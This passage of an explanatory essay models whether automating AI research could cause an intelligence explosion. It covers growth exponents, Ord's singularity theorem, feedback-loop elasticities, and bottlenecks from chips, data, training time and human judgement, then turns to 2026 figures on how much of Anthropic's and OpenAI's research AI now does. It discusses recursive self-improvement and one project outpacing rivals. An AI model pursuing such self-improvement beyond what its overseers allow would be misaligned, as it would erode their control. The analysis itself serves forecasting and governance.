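Here *δ* is the productivity of one researcher. The exponent *λ* accounts for researchers who work at the same time and sometimes run the same experiment or get in each other's way. Because of this, twice as many researchers usually produce less than twice as many ideas. If *λ* is 0.8, they produce about 1.7 times as many. The exponent *β* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If *β* is 0.5, then after technology has improved a hundredfold, the same researchers produce a tenth of the percentage growth they did before.

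With a fixed number of human researchers, *A* appears only in the last term, so *p* is 1 − *β*. That is below one whenever ideas get harder to find. Machine researchers change the exponent because better technology also makes more of them. If *C* is the number of chips and *A* the amount of research work each chip can do, the research workforce is *C* × *A*. Putting this in place of *L* gives

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta\,(CA)^{\lambda}A^{1-\beta} = \delta\,C^{\lambda}A^{1+\lambda-\beta}$$

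With the stock of chips fixed, *δC*^λ is a constant, and the growth exponent is

$$p = 1 + \lambda - \beta$$

Growth therefore accelerates if *λ* is greater than *β*, meaning that the growth of the machine workforce outweighs the rising difficulty of the work. Full automation raises the exponent by *λ*, so if *λ* is 0.8 and *β* is 0.5, the exponent rises from 0.5 with a fixed human workforce to 1.3 with a machine workforce. The exponent would rise gradually if AI took over the work gradually.

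This derivation treats better AI as more AI, so a chip that does twice the work counts as two researchers, even if neither is cleverer than before. Ord therefore calls the result an efficiency explosion or a labour explosion, and regards it as something of a lower bound, since AI could also work on becoming more intelligent. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) objects to a related assumption, that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, a leading researcher. In its own model, feedback can run through either the share of research tasks that AI can do or the amount of work AI gets out of each chip on those tasks.

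### Two numbers with the same name

Many papers use a different number, the return to research, *r*. It is the number of times technology doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. In Jones's model with steady growth, *r* equals *λ*/*β*. This fraction is above one exactly when *λ* is greater than *β*, so an *r* above one and a *p* above one are the same condition. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, give a formula that amounts to

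$$p = 1 + \beta\,(r-1)$$

Ord uses *r* for the growth exponent, while *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses it for the return to research. The two numbers are equal when *β* is one, but can otherwise differ widely. The return to research determines whether growth accelerates, but how sharply it accelerates also depends on *β*. For example, a return of 1.5 means a growth exponent of 1.3 if *β* is 0.6, but only 1.1 if *β* is 0.2. With the *k* used above, a thousandfold gain would take about four years in the first case and seven in the second.

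Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) illustrates the return to research with an imaginary AI that writes one paper a month. Two papers are enough to double its efficiency, after which the same chips can run two copies. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18, the doublings last 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If the second doubling takes only three papers, and each later one takes 1.5 times as many as the last, the doublings last 2, 1.5 and 1.125 months, and the whole series fits into eight months. Research gets harder in both cases, but progress accelerates if the number of AIs grows faster than the number of papers needed per doubling. In the first case, *r* is 0.63 and *p* is 0.42. In the second, *r* is 1.71 and *p* is 1.42.

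A feedback loop can produce dramatic progress even if it fizzles because the return to research, *r*, is below one. Forethought considers a case in which *r* is 0.7 and the first doubling of technology takes a month. Each later doubling takes about 35 per cent longer than the last, but technology still improves roughly thirtyfold in under a year.

### Continuing, accelerating and reaching infinity

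For a chain reaction, "above one" refers to the multiplication factor, not the growth exponent. Fermi's pile had a multiplication factor above one, and its reaction rate doubled every two minutes until Fermi shut it down. The doubling time never shortened, so the growth was exponential, with a growth exponent of exactly one.

For AI, the effect of such a chain depends on the size of each improvement. In the earlier example, where every improvement leads to 1.1 more, fifty rounds produce about 1,160 improvements. If each adds the same fixed amount, technology eventually grows by a steady 10 per cent or so a round, like the pile. If each adds 1 per cent to the current level, technology grows by 1 per cent in the first round and nearly triples in the fiftieth, for a total gain of about 100,000-fold. Growth in this second case keeps accelerating, though the level is still finite after any number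 of rounds.

A runaway can therefore mean a chain that doesn't die out, growth that keeps getting faster, or growth that reaches infinity in finite time. People often use the same term for different meanings. Chan and colleagues use "intelligence explosion" broadly, to mean years of progress in months. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, reserve the term for AI capabilities that go to infinity in finite time. They are more interested in self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress keeps speeding up with no growth in human researchers or computing power.

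Ord doubts that anyone working on these models expects real technology to become infinite. The equation must stop describing the world by the date at which it reaches infinity. This matters mainly because many forecasts use the same equation for the years before that date.

### Faster and faster, but never infinite

In the equation with *A*ᵖ, all accelerating growth reaches infinity in a finite time, because each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time the previous one took. With a *p* of 1.2, the first doubling takes 0.92 years and each later one takes 87 per cent as long as the one before, so the endless series of doublings takes 7.1 years in total.

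Ord shows that this is a peculiarity of the equation. If the rate of progress is instead proportional to *A* × log *A*, each doubling still takes less time than the last, but the times shrink roughly like 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. The sum of those fractions has no limit, so growth accelerates forever without becoming infinite in a finite time. Ord thinks this could happen if each AI researcher became slightly more productive as the number of researchers grew, perhaps because they learned from each other. It would be a narrow case, since a little duplicated effort could prevent it.

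The equation assumes that each improvement helps with the next one immediately, but somebody first has to test it, build it into a new system and put that system to work. If every round of research takes three months, there can be only forty rounds in ten years. Each brings a finite gain, so the total is also finite, however large the gains are. The same holds if rounds get shorter but never shorter than, say, a day.

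Li and colleagues prove a similar result for a version of Jones's model in which better AI joins the research workforce only after a fixed delay. Any such delay, however short, prevents *A* from becoming infinite in finite time, but growth can still be very fast. With a delay of three months and a return to research of 1.386, the logarithm of *A* eventually doubles about every six months. At that rate, a technology that had improved a hundredfold would have improved ten-thousandfold six months later, and a hundred-million-fold six months after that.

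Ord's singularity theorem gives the exact conditions for technology that improves in rounds to reach infinity in a finite time. The lengths of the rounds, called generation times, must add up to a finite total even over infinitely many rounds, and the level of technology must rise above every finite limit. Exceeding one condition does not make up for failing the other.

The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff gave an example in 1985. Imagine that AI does the research behind faster chips and runs on those chips. The first doubling of computing speed takes two years. The researchers now think twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year, the third takes half a year, and so on:

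$$2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + \dots = 4 \text{ years}$$

The generation times add up to four years, and speed rises without limit, so both conditions hold. The gain per round does not have to be large. Ord calculates that if the *n*th round lasts 1/*n*^1.01 years and adds only 1/*n* to the level of technology, the level still reaches infinity in about a century. But if the *n*th round lasts 1/*n* years, the level never reaches infinity, even if every round multiplies it by an astronomical number.

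Solomonoff's example is unrealistic, as Ord acknowledges, because chips have kept getting harder to improve and take time to manufacture. But the theorem shows that generation times are worth watching, and Ord suggests that governments might require leading AI companies to report them, especially for the long training runs that produce new models.

### The stages of an explosion

Ord expects generation times to fall a long way and then stop falling. Some loops are already very short. An AI can rewrite the software that guides its work in seconds, but it will probably soon run out of useful changes unless the underlying model also improves. Designing a better way to train models takes months, and replacing the most advanced machines for printing chips takes decades.

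An explosion would then have several stages. Before it begins, human researchers produce exponential growth. As AI takes over the work, each round of the feedback loop gets shorter and growth accelerates. Once the rounds cannot get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again, but much faster than before. Finally, technology approaches a ceiling and growth levels off.

Suppose each round doubles the level of technology and takes a year when people do the research. If AI gradually cuts a round to one month, and no further, annual growth rises from twofold to about 4,000-fold, then stays there until technology nears its ceiling. Growth accelerates only for a limited period and never becomes infinite. It is uncertain whether each round would keep bringing the same percentage gain, and Ord allows for other patterns.

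The ceiling could be far below perfect intelligence. Ord lists several lower ones, including the best that silicon chips or neural networks can do and the limits of the available training data, since some knowledge may never have been written down. An explosion could therefore leave AI far more capable than people at many things but still poor at others.

### How visible would the threshold be?

Li and colleagues calculated how hard it would be to recognise an intelligence explosion from its early growth, under conditions very favourable to the observer. They treat progress as a series of separate ideas that arrive at random intervals. The observer sees every idea, knows the starting pace, and knows exactly how much each idea would speed up the search for the next if growth were accelerating. The observer only has to work out whether growth is accelerating or steadily exponential.

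In their illustration, *p* is 1.39 and technology initially grows at a rate that would double it every 4.5 months. If each idea improves technology by 1 per cent, the observer needs to see 130 ideas to keep the chance of error to 5 per cent. That takes nearly seven months, leaving about ten on average before technology reaches infinity in the model. The warning comes much later when progress comes in a few large steps. If each idea doubles technology, nine ideas are enough, but they take about 17 months and leave less than two.

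The task is far harder near the threshold. By Li and colleagues' approximate formula, an observer of a loop with a *p* of 1.01 would need to see nearly ninety doublings. Dates are also hard to forecast there, because the time to infinity, 1/(*k*(*p* − 1)), grows without limit as *p* approaches one. Li and colleagues prove that if *p* could lie anywhere just above one, the average waiting time is infinite even though the model guarantees an explosion.

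More fundamentally, Ord argues that no finite set of measurements can settle whether growth will ever reach infinity, unless we make strong assumptions about the shape of the curve. The answer depends on the curve's whole future course, and slow growth now could precede fast growth later. An exponent above one today is some evidence of an explosion, but we would also want to know whether the exponent is rising or falling and how much shorter the rounds can get.

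The choice of measure can also mislead, as it does with chess ratings. Some measures can go to infinity without anything extraordinary happening. For example, the average time a machine runs between failures becomes infinite when the machine has only gone from making very few mistakes to making none. Ord points out that METR's time horizon is similar. An infinite horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task that METR tests, and an AI could achieve it while still lacking other human skills.

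### Adding up the loops

The growth equation describes AI research as a single loop. In practice, better AI can help in several ways at once, and Cunningham and colleagues provide a rule for combining them that uses elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output caused by a 1 per cent change in an input. If a bakery can make 0.6 per cent more bread with 1 per cent more flour, the elasticity is 0.6.

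The basic model has two loops. In one, better algorithms directly affect how easily researchers find the next improvement. In the other, called the core feedback loop, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds better algorithms. The strength of each loop is the product of the elasticities along it, and the sum of the two strengths is compared with one.

Suppose that a 1 per cent improvement in algorithms makes AI 0.8 per cent more capable, and that 1 per cent more capable AI raises the rate of discovery by 0.5 per cent. The core loop has a strength of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. If the direct loop has a strength of 0.5, then

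$$0.5 + (0.8 \times 0.5) = 0.9$$

and growth slows down over time. Now suppose that AI becomes more useful to researchers, and the second elasticity in the core loop rises from 0.5 to 0.75:

$$0.5 + (0.8 \times 0.75) = 1.1$$

Growth now accelerates. The elasticities within a loop multiply, so a single very weak link can make the whole loop useless. Two loops that are each too weak to cause acceleration can still cause it together, because their effects add.

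The loops' total strength is the growth exponent. In Jones's model with machine researchers, the direct loop has strength 1 − *β* and the loop through the workforce has strength *λ*, so the total is 1 + *λ* − *β*. The new rule has the advantage that it still works when the elasticities change. A loop can be strong enough for acceleration today and too weak next year, in which case growth accelerates only temporarily.

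Better AI also earns more revenue, which pays for more chips and data, which lead to better AI. Such loops can run through one company's budget or through the whole economy. Because chips and data now accumulate alongside algorithms, the simple sum no longer works. The general test for acceleration uses the largest eigenvalue of a table of elasticities, a single number that measures the combined strength of all the loops.

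Under some simplifying assumptions, the test is again whether the loops add up to more than 1, once the core loop is divided by one minus the direct loop. In the weaker example above, this gives 0.4/(1 − 0.5) = 0.8, which is too low. If the loops through chips and data add 0.3, the total is 1.1 and progress accelerates, though only as fast as companies can build data centres.

Under this rule, the core loop depends only on abilities that help AI find better algorithms. An AI might get much better at this without getting much better at managing a company or treating patients. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish an acceleration in narrow abilities, which could happen on its own, from one that spreads to the economy.

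### A threshold in a research system

None of these conditions mentions how intelligent an AI has to be. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, makes this explicit with a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for the spread of a disease:

$$R = \frac{\chi\,a}{\sigma}$$

In this formula, *a* is the amount by which better AI could raise research productivity, *χ* is the share of that benefit that survives testing, training and deployment, and *σ* is the rate at which further progress gets harder. Improvements reinforce one another when *R* is above one. If the three quantities are constant and there is no delay, *R* reduces to the return to research, with *χa* in place of *λ* and *σ* in place of *β*.

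Two laboratories with the same AI could be on opposite sides of the threshold. If *a* is 1 and *σ* is 0.6, a laboratory that uses 90 per cent of the benefit has an *R* of 1.5. One that uses only 40 per cent, because its staff are slow to check results or its experiments wait for chips, has an *R* of 0.67. The second laboratory might cross the threshold by reorganising its work, without changing its AI. A laboratory that keeps people in charge of checking could also be above the threshold if they check quickly enough.

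Fast progress is therefore poor evidence that a laboratory has crossed the threshold. In Burtsev's simplest model, more money and chips speed up research without changing *R*, much as a higher *k* speeds up the growth equation without changing *p*. A rich laboratory can make rapid progress while still below the threshold, and a laboratory just above it may see no obvious change. Even with unlimited resources, the time needed to produce a successor limits the speed of the feedback. If *R* is 1.2 and each cycle takes three months, the extra progress caused by an improvement takes at least about 11 months to double.

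The system can also span several laboratories. Suppose two laboratories each have a reproduction number of 0.7 from their own improvements, and each gains another 0.4 from the other's through published papers, shared software or staff who change jobs. The combined number is 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1, so together they can sustain feedback that neither could sustain alone. If one stops sharing while still learning from the other, the other can no longer improve on its discoveries and pass them back, and the number for the pair falls to 0.7.

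If only a network of laboratories can cross the threshold, the acceleration is more likely to be shared among them. A project that kept its work secret would then lose some of the feedback, as well as the revenue that Hanson had in mind. FOOM requires a loop inside one project that is strong enough to cross the threshold without the other laboratories, and short enough for the project to extend its lead faster than rivals can copy its advances.

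## How bottlenecks weaken the loop

The growth equation treats research as one kind of work, so enough AI labour can make up for a shortage of anything else. Real research consists of many tasks, some of which may need people, chips or time that better software cannot supply. How much these tasks weaken the loop depends on whether the inputs are substitutes, which can replace one another, or complements, which are needed together.

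*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2018) studies the case of complements, starting from an observation by the economist William Baumol. Farming became so productive that it now makes up a small share of the economy, while services that are hard to improve make up a growing share. Growth may therefore depend less on what people do well than on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

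The same can happen in research. Suppose AI takes over half of all research tasks and then automation stops. The researchers who did those tasks move to the others, so progress gets a boost. After that, extra chips add little because the remaining human tasks limit progress, and long-run growth returns to its old rate. Now suppose AI takes over a tenth of the remaining tasks every year. A fixed staff then has fewer tasks to cover, so the number of people on each one rises by about 11 per cent a year. Growth becomes permanently faster, but it doesn't keep accelerating. In the model of Aghion and colleagues, growth explodes only if AI does every task or, when tasks can replace one another fairly easily, enough of them.

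### A ceiling on research output

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Karthik Tadepalli, a researcher at GovAI, derives a limit on how much research a laboratory can do while some tasks still need people:

$$\text{research output} \le L\,(1-\alpha)^{-1/(1-\sigma)}$$

*L* is what the human staff could produce alone, and *α* is the share of tasks that AI can do. The elasticity of substitution, *σ*, measures how easily extra work on one task makes up for a shortage on another. *σ* is between zero and one when tasks are complements.

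If *σ* is near zero, research needs its tasks done in fixed proportions, as a bicycle needs two wheels for every frame. When AI can do 90 per cent of the tasks, the whole staff can work on the remaining tenth and do ten times as much of it, so output can rise at most tenfold. Thorstad described this limit. With a higher *σ*, plentiful AI work partly makes up for scarce human work. For example, AI might analyse each result so thoroughly that people have fewer decisions to make.

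| Share of tasks AI can do | Ceiling if *σ* is near 0 | Ceiling if *σ* is 0.5 | Ceiling if *σ* is 0.61 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times human level | 4 times | About 6 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 100 times | About 366 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 10,000 times | About 134,000 times |

Tadepalli uses 0.61 because it is the value in GATE, Epoch AI's model of how automation affects the economy. Economists usually base such values on how easily machines replace labour across the whole economy, which may be a poor guide to AI research. He considers values from zero to 0.83, and at the top value the ceiling for 90 per cent automation is about 760,000 times human level. We can be fairly confident that there is a ceiling if the tasks are complements, but we have very little idea how high it is.

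A laboratory would also need a great deal of AI labour to get near the ceiling on its output. If AI can do 90 per cent of the tasks and the elasticity of substitution between tasks (*σ*) is 0.61, AI labour equal to a hundred times the human staff raises output about 68-fold, and a thousand times the human staff raises it only about 206-fold.

### More tasks and more work per chip

Tadepalli's main result is that acceleration lasts only if AI improves fast enough in both capability, the share of research tasks it can do, and efficiency, the amount of work it does per chip.

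Gains in efficiency and gains in capability cannot replace each other. If the share of tasks that AI can do stops growing, more efficient AI only brings research output closer to a fixed limit. If AI learns more tasks without becoming more efficient, it must divide the same chips among more tasks, and output still cannot exceed the total supply of human and AI labour. For example, if the chips supply five times as much labour as the human staff, output will be at most six times the human level, even if AI can do 99.9 per cent of the tasks.

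Suppose that a 1 per cent improvement in technology raises efficiency by *η* per cent and shrinks the human-only share of tasks by *μ* per cent. With *λ* and *β* from Jones's model, where *λ* allows for duplicated work and *β* for ideas getting harder to find, growth keeps accelerating only if

$$\lambda\eta > \beta \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{\lambda\mu}{1-\sigma} > \beta$$

Suppose *λ* is 0.8, *β* is 0.5, *σ* is 0.61, *η* is 1 and *μ* is 0.2. Efficiency is then 0.8, well above the threshold of 0.5, but capability is only 0.41, so growth eventually slows. Raising *η* to 10 would not prevent this. Raising *μ* to 0.3 instead would bring capability up to 0.62, and growth would accelerate.

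In this model people always keep some share of the work, so acceleration doesn't require full automation. Aghion and colleagues describe automation that proceeds steadily, but here better AI speeds it up. Tadepalli's estimates suggest that efficiency is more likely than capability to fall short. But his model counts only the chips that run AI researchers, not the chips they need for experiments.

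### Chips for experiments

An AI might think of a new training method in seconds but need thousands of chips to test it. If the number of AI researchers grows a thousandfold while the number of chips stays the same, most of their ideas could have to wait to be tested.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well research labour can replace computing power. If the elasticity of substitution between the two is above one, chips do not limit research for long, and a software intelligence explosion requires only that *λ* exceed *β*, as before. If it is below one, the fixed stock of chips caps research effort. Progress could then accelerate only if it would also accelerate with a fixed human staff, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

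Whitfill and Wu used 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over this period. A company that responds by using far more computing per employee probably finds it easy to substitute one for the other. When they counted raw computing power, they estimated an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, which makes computing and labour strong substitutes.

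They then counted experiments close in size to the latest models instead. These became more expensive as the models grew, and the estimate fell to −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that experiments and labour are perfect complements. The same data therefore support opposite conclusions, depending on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments.

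The data are also weak. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed that it was always a third of training computing, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs used only 10 per cent of OpenAI's research and development computing that year, and experiments the other 90 per cent. Using the wrong ratio does little harm if the true ratio stayed constant, but if it changed, the error could badly distort the estimate based on large experiments. The more optimistic estimate falls from 2.58 to 0.89, slightly below the critical value of one, if chip prices are calculated differently.

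Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives several reasons why a fixed stock of chips might still be enough. With more efficient algorithms, each experiment needs less computing power, so the same chips can run more of them. Small experiments can also be informative. For example, OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. Automated researchers could find bugs before a run begins, choose the most informative experiments and stop each one as soon as the answer is clear.

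More efficient algorithms don't reduce the compute needed for experiments if those experiments must keep pace with the latest models. An algorithm that makes training ten times as efficient also lets a company build a more ambitious model, and an experiment near that model's scale needs as many chips as before. Better experimental design is a stronger reply to the bottleneck argument, but to sustain an explosion, AI would have to keep getting better at learning from small experiments. In Whitfill and Wu's analysis, a one-time improvement that lets researchers learn from experiments a thousandth of full size makes research faster but doesn't change the condition for acceleration.

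### Improvements that need scale

Chips may limit progress in another way, because some algorithms bring large gains only in large models. An earlier study estimated that between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms cut the computing power needed to reach a given performance by a factor of 22,000. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) looked for the source of this gain by training small models with and without the main inventions of the period.

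At small scale, the inventions that Gundlach and colleagues tested brought a combined efficiency gain of less than tenfold. But the advantage of the transformer over the LSTM, an older design for processing text, grew with the amount of computing. The transformer needed about an eighth as much computing to reach an easy target and a twenty-ninth as much to reach a harder one. When the researchers extrapolated to about 10²² operations, a typical amount for training a notable model in 2023, they could account for a 3,360-fold gain. On a logarithmic scale, 88 per cent of that gain came from the switch to transformers and a better balance between the size of a model and the amount of text it learns from. Both changes matter more in larger models.

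For someone with a small, fixed computing budget, algorithms may have improved only about twentyfold over the same period. If future improvements are similar, AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips could not benefit from most of them. They might miss the best ones, because a method that greatly improves a large model can make little difference in a small test.

However, this is a long extrapolation. The largest transformer in the experiments had only 29 million parameters, and the leading models of 2023 used more computing power than even the extrapolation covers. Gundlach and colleagues also did not test the effects of better data or of the reinforcement learning behind much of the progress since 2023.

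Forethought also worries that researchers with a fixed stock of chips would soon run out of easy improvements, because in the past, growth in computing let them find new ones at each scale. Partly for this reason, it lowered its best guess for the return to research from between 1 and 4 to between 0.5 and 2. The new range is consistent with either an intelligence explosion or progress that peters out.

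Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the most extreme case with a formula. If *A* is the quality of algorithms and *T* the computing power for training, ability is *T* multiplied by the smaller of *A* and *T*. With *T* fixed at 100, raising *A* from 10 to 100 makes AI ten times as capable, but raising it further achieves nothing. They also offer a good reply, which is that companies may have found algorithms that suit large models because they expected to build large models. If their supply of chips were fixed, they would have reason to look for methods that make better use of small training runs, as university laboratories already do. We can't tell from past progress how many such methods there are to find.

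### Data

Some apparent progress in algorithms may be progress in data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* raises the possibility that better data explains most of the gains. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* compares improvements in model design since GPT-2 with improvements in training text. GPT-2 was trained mostly on about nine billion tokens (pieces of words) from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. By 2025, open datasets covered far more of the internet, and their makers trained a program to predict which text would improve a model. On what the podcast calls a naive interpretation, data work like this accounts for most of the progress between 2019 and 2024.

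Training data could weaken the loop because human-written text is limited, and filtering helps less when the text is already well filtered. Cunningham and colleagues think such filtering may be a one-time boost. They are more hopeful about the data companies use later in training, such as reinforcement learning tasks, because AI could help design them.

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers the objection that AI would need millions of worked examples of every job, which could take years or decades to collect. It concludes that the need for data would slow an intelligence explosion but not stop it. This conclusion seems more likely to hold for AI research than for most jobs. An AI company can record its own researchers at work and score many of their results by computer, but it needs access to hospitals to learn how nurses work.

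### Training time

If every new model needs months of training, each cycle of the loop takes at least that long. Forethought replies that developers can use some of their efficiency gains to shorten training. Suppose training takes two months and better algorithms make it 30 times as efficient. Developers could train the next model in a third of the time, about three weeks, and still use the remaining tenfold gain to make it more capable. If they keep doing this, each run will be shorter than the last. Training time is also partly a choice. Companies accept long runs today because the resulting models stay useful for a while, but they would prefer shorter runs if models went out of date in weeks. AI could also improve finished models through prompting, brief additional training or better software around them.

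Forethought expects training time to delay an intelligence explosion rather than prevent it. The weak point in this view is that efficiency gains used to shorten training runs can't also be used to make models more capable. If the remaining gains in capability are too small, runs will get shorter but each new model will contribute less to research. Even if runs never took less than three weeks, there would still be about 17 generations of models a year.

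### Human judgement

In Tadepalli's terms, choosing what to try and judging the results may be among the last tasks that only people can do. They may take up little of a researcher's day, but they become the main limit once AI does everything else.

A test by METR provides some evidence for this limit. It measured how far AI agents could speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors initially cost more, about $2,500 for each 1 per cent gain in speed, but their returns fell much more slowly. Cunningham and colleagues compare the agents to apple pickers who quickly strip the lower branches but cannot reach the higher ones.

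This limit may be easing, however. Anthropic compared the decisions its models and human researchers made in AI research. The models it released in 2025 made the better choice half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64 per cent of the time in April 2026. This is only a partial test, because choosing a good next step is easier than directing a research programme for a year. But if AI acquires good research judgement, it will ease other bottlenecks too, because a laboratory that picks better experiments needs fewer chips to make the same progress. Tadepalli's model probably understates this effect, because it treats an AI that chooses research directions better than any human as just a cheaper way of doing the same task.

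### Growth spurts

AI will probably improve some parts of AI development much sooner than others. Cunningham and colleagues show how this can cause a growth spurt, in which progress accelerates for a while and then stalls.

Suppose training a model involves two processes that each need 50 chips. AI is good at improving one of them but cannot help with the other. If it makes the first process ten times as efficient, the total falls from 100 chips to 55. Making it a hundred times as efficient reduces the total only to 50.5. The general formula is

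$$\frac{1}{A} = \frac{1}{A_1} + \frac{1}{A_2}$$

where *A* is overall efficiency and *A*₁ and *A*₂ are the efficiencies of the two processes. However much AI improves one process, overall efficiency can at most double. The feedback also gets weaker along the way. At the start, a 1 per cent improvement in the first process raises overall efficiency by 0.5 per cent, but after a tenfold improvement it adds only about 0.09 per cent.

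A spurt can also end because an algorithm gets close to its limit. If the low-level code that runs on the chips already achieves half of the best possible performance, AI can at most double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking results takes few resources, such as making a finished model run faster, and least where it takes many, such as designing a new kind of model.

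A spurt could look just like the beginning of an intelligence explosion while it lasts. They differ in whether AI starts to improve the slow process before the gains from the fast one run out. If it does so repeatedly, a series of spurts could add up to long-term acceleration.

### Narrow and broad acceleration

The loop needs only the narrow abilities that help AI find better algorithms. The broad abilities that matter to the economy will accelerate too only if they gain enough from each improvement in algorithms. Suppose the first doubling of algorithmic efficiency makes AI 20 per cent better at managing a business, the next 10 per cent, the next 5 per cent and so on. Algorithms could then become a million times more efficient without AI becoming even one and a half times as good at management. This might happen if broad abilities depend on data that only practical experience can supply.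 AI might then advance rapidly in mathematics and computational chemistry while improving slowly at less self-contained work.

The separation may not last. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a narrow system trying to raise its benchmark scores might discover an algorithm that learns from very few examples, or one that keeps learning while in use. Either would help AI master jobs with little data. Until then, a company with a narrow acceleration could lead the world in algorithms without being much better than its rivals at building factories or winning political support.

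### When bottlenecks delay and when they prevent

All of these bottlenecks can be judged by how quickly better AI loosens them. Suppose that a 1 per cent improvement in technology relaxes the tightest limit on research by *m* per cent, perhaps because experiments need fewer chips or because fewer tasks need people. The growth exponent is then

$$p = 1 + \lambda m - \beta$$

A bottleneck delays an explosion without preventing it if *λm* stays above *β*, but prevents lasting acceleration if *λm* stays below *β*. With *λ* at 0.8 and *β* at 0.5, *m* must be above 0.625 for an explosion. If technology starts out growing at 70 per cent a year, a thousandfold improvement takes about four years when *m* is 1 and about eight when it is 0.7. When *m* is 0.5, it takes about 14 years, and each doubling takes longer than the one before. If better AI does nothing to relax the limit, *m* is zero and growth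 slows as it would with a fixed human staff.

The tightest limit may change as progress continues. A laboratory might solve its shortage of human judgement and then run out of chips for experiments, so *m* has to stay high enough under each new limit.

Bottlenecks that prevent lasting acceleration could still allow a large surge. If AI could do 90 per cent of research tasks and AI labour were almost unlimited, the ceiling would be between 10 and 366 times the human level for the values of *σ* in the table. With *λ* at 0.8, progress would at first be between about 6 and 110 times as fast as with people alone. It would then slow as ideas became harder to find, but by then AI might have made as much progress as people alone would have made in many years.

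A chip shortage that prevents a software intelligence explosion may only delay the broader one Forethought describes, in which AI and robots build more chip factories.

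## What measurements of AI research show

People can try to measure whether better AI relaxes the limits on research quickly enough for progress to keep accelerating. In 2026, AI companies published figures on how much of their own research AI does, and economists used these and older data to estimate how strongly better AI speeds up further AI research. AI's share of the work is high and rising fast. The estimates of feedback strength range from far below the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration to slightly above it.

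### How much of the work AI does

Code is the easiest part of AI research to count. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code merged into the company's codebase as of May 2026. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Code, a tool that lets the model edit and run programs. Anthropic's leaders have put the share at 90 per cent or more, but their figure includes scripts and experimental code.

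In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as many lines of code a day as in 2024. Anthropic thinks this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because line counts do not measure quality. If Claude writes 80 per cent of that code, the other 20 per cent is still 1.6 times what an engineer merged in 2024. Engineers are probably not typing more than they used to. That 20 per cent includes code that other software generates and some of Claude's code that the company failed to attribute to it.

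In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced a broader measure. It uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part in a task, to AL5, where AI does the task without human involvement. At AL4, AI does most of the task from high-level instructions while people only supervise. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Claude led about 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. It was at least a collaborator in more than 90 per cent of the work and fully autonomous in none of it.

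To get these figures, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from July's work logs, Slack messages and documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then investigated how much AI contributed to each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the level of contribution. The 26 per cent is therefore one Claude model's assessment of the work of others. A task counts towards that share only once AI leads the work rather than collaborating on it, so steady improvement could produce a steep rise, as with the 50-step job.

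OpenAI's best-known figure, reported in July 2026, is that the share of its research computing used for "internal coding inference", meaning running AI models on its own coding work, had grown a hundredfold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues, who quote the figure, found no data on the share itself. It must have started at 1 per cent or less, since no share can exceed 100 per cent, but it could have risen from 0.05 to 5 per cent or from 0.5 to 50 per cent. The growth suggests that OpenAI finds its agents much more useful than before, but it doesn't measure how much faster they make its research.

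Tests of particular research skills show large gains where the goal is clear. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 achieved about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview about a 52-fold speedup in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup. The size of the gain depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, so the 52-fold result doesn't mean real training runs became 52 times as fast.

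In a more open-ended test, Anthropic asked Claude agents to find ways for a weaker model to supervise a stronger one. The score was the share they closed of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 per cent of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed every experiment, though people had chosen the problem and the scoring. But the method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

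The choice of test cases weakens the evidence on research judgement. Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64 per cent of the time on 129 moments that Anthropic had picked because the researcher was about to take a wrong turn. On 127 other moments, where the researcher had made a strong choice, the models' suggestions were better only about 20 per cent of the time. The trend is still informative, because five months earlier Claude Opus 4.5 had beaten the researchers only 51 per cent of the time on the first kind of moment.

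### How much faster people work

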